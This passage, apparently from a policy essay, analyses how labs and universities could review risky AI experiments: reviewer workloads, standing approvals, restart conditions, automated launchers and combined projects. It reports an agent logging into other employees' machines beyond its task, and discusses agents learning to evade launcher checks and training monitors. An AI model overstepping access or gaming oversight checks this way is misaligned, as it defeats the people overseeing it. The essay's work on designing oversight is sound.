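| Notification | 96 | 2 | 192 | 192 |
| High-risk step | 120 | 20 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| All decisions | 256 | | 3,792 | 25,392 |
| Full-time reviewers | | | 1.9 | 12.7 |

Reviewing every run for an hour would take 50 people. Combining standing approval with separate review takes about two, who spend almost two-thirds of their time on 120 steps. A step may cover more than one run, since consent to use a real network could apply to a whole evaluation.

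The total depends heavily on the number of high-risk steps. If they rise tenfold, the lab needs nearly 13 reviewers. This could happen without anyone becoming reckless, for example if most programs switched to a new model in the highest class. The lab might be tempted to keep its two reviewers and cut each review from 20 hours to two. That would keep the total hours the same, but it would go some way toward repeating what happened at Johns Hopkins.

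Even 120 steps would be a problem if they arrived together. A new flagship model might produce 30 in one month, which would take 600 hours to review. Two reviewers together have about 330 working hours a month, so the last team in the queue would wait almost two months. The lab could borrow trained reviewers from other departments, provided they didn't review their own projects.

The table also leaves out the cost of monitoring the runs that nobody reviews separately. A standing approval saves reviewers' time partly by moving the work to automated systems. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. For a large lab, this would probably cost far more than two salaries. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the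 work.

### A harmless program with a surprising result

Suppose one of the 40 programs trains a model to find errors in spreadsheets, and a routine check shows that the newest version can break into most of the lab's practice computers. Nothing in the program's aim suggested this. That result is a change trigger, so the standing approval should stop covering any run in which the model has tools.

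Stopping all work would be a mistake, because the team has to find out whether the result is real. The approval could allow a small set of confirmation tests in a sealed environment, provided the team tells the reviewer at once. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests the answer may come quickly. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a few days of evaluations, along with expert assessments, were enough to change how the company classified the model.

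The reviewer should also examine the work done before a test revealed the skill. The model may have had it for weeks, during which the team would have been running the model under rules meant for a weaker one. Such late discoveries are plausible. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. The company judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities to be low.

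Deciding when the program may restart is harder. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for sending its safeguards to a board committee without publishing the standard the committee would apply, so that outsiders learn nothing even if everyone follows the process. The criticism is reasonable, and it applies to any lab that writes its restart conditions after the surprise, when the people writing them already want to resume. The program's original approval could include the restart conditions. For the spreadsheet model, they might be a verified seal, a live monitor that had caught a staged escape, and a new ceiling on the hacking score.

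### A university group with an open model

A professor and four students download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can obtain, and plan to fine-tune it on examples of computer attacks. They want to know how little data it takes to teach the model to carry out such attacks. They have no safety framework, and this kind of work generally doesn't need IRB review because it has no human participants.

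The mixed design requires a reviewer, which this group may not have. Its university could create one without waiting for a new law. In 2025, for example, the University of Washington reinterpreted "human subject" so that its IRB would review some AI research on anonymized data that had not needed review before. That change protects the people in the data. A university would need a different committee, with security experts, to protect everyone else.

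The workload would be small. One program approval at 30 hours and two high-risk steps at 20 hours each would take 70 hours a year, even if the group did several thousand runs. The paperwork would burden the five researchers more than it would a company, so the university should supply a standard sealed environment that already has its own approval. A group that used it could skip most of the form.

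The committee can't stop other people from downloading the same model and training it on the same attacks. This lowers d for experiments that stay on the group's own machine. It lowers d much less for publishing the fine-tuned weights, because that would give people a finished tool that many of them couldn't have made themselves. The committee could allow the experiments under a standing approval and require a separate decision before the group releases the model or its training data.

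The design doesn't cover a hobbyist who does the same work at home. Reviewing work at universities would still reach the people most likely to publish their methods, but it might push a few impatient researchers to work outside their institution.

### An agent that chooses its next experiment

An AI agent that runs its own research can propose experiments faster than people can read them. Karpathy's system proposed 700 in two days. If only 1% of those had been high-risk steps, reviewing them at 20 hours each would have taken 140 hours.

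The agent therefore needs limits that software can enforce. The software that launches runs would check each proposal against the approved settings, as it would for a human team. Proposals within the limits would start immediately, and others would wait for human review while the agent works on something else. A reviewer could also cap the number of high-risk requests, so that the agent has to choose the few it needs most.

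The agent shouldn't decide which of its own proposals are high-risk. OpenAI added new safeguards, replayed cases in which a long-running agent had gone beyond its task, and described some of the actions the safeguards still missed. In one case, the agent noticed that a machine it had been using was gone. It then logged in to other machines under its user's name and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, with no good reason. OpenAI judged the missed actions low in severity. But such an agent could exceed its approved limits without proposing an experiment for a launcher to check, so the limits must also cover its network access.

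The agent may also learn to get past the check. If training rewards it for finishing experiments, and proposals with certain words go to a slow human queue, it may learn to leave those words out. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it added a monitor to its training environments, and modified the monitor so that training would not give the model a reason to evade it. A launcher that reads the actual settings is harder to evade than one that reads the agent's description of them, but an agent that can write code may find settings the launcher doesn't examine.

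### A dangerous project in harmless pieces

Suppose one team collects working computer attacks to train a filter that blocks them. A second team builds an agent that can work for several days without help. A third removes a model's tendency to refuse requests so that evaluators can measure its full ability. Each team has a good reason and an approval. If somebody then trains the third team's model on the first team's data and runs it in the second team's agent, the lab has an autonomous attack system that no reviewer considered.

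The decision rule fails here if the lab applies it to each piece separately. Collecting data in a locked folder may have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm, so a separate review is worth $1.50 under the rule. The same is true of the other pieces. Nearly all the danger appears when the lab combines them, and that step might look like an ordinary training run.

The lab could set its launcher to hold a run for review if the run uses material from two programs and at least one item carries a warning label. To make this possible, the lab's computers would record which models, data sets and tools went into each run, and which earlier runs had produced them. Without labels, 40 programs could form 780 pairs, and a two-hour notification for every pair would take 1,560 hours. If only perhaps five programs' products carried labels, a reviewer would see far fewer cases.

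The reviewer who approves the combination should see the whole history, including what each team originally said its work was for. With that history, the reviewer could often decide quickly. An evaluator who needs all three pieces to measure the worst case can say so, and the reviewer can require a sealed environment. Someone who split up a project to avoid review will have more trouble explaining why the pieces now belong together.

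File records won't catch everything. A researcher can remember a method from one program and rebuild it in another, though regular meetings between reviewers of different programs within a lab might catch some of these cases. Two companies can also each do half of a project without either having a complete record. Detecting this would require someone outside both companies who was allowed to see both sets of records.
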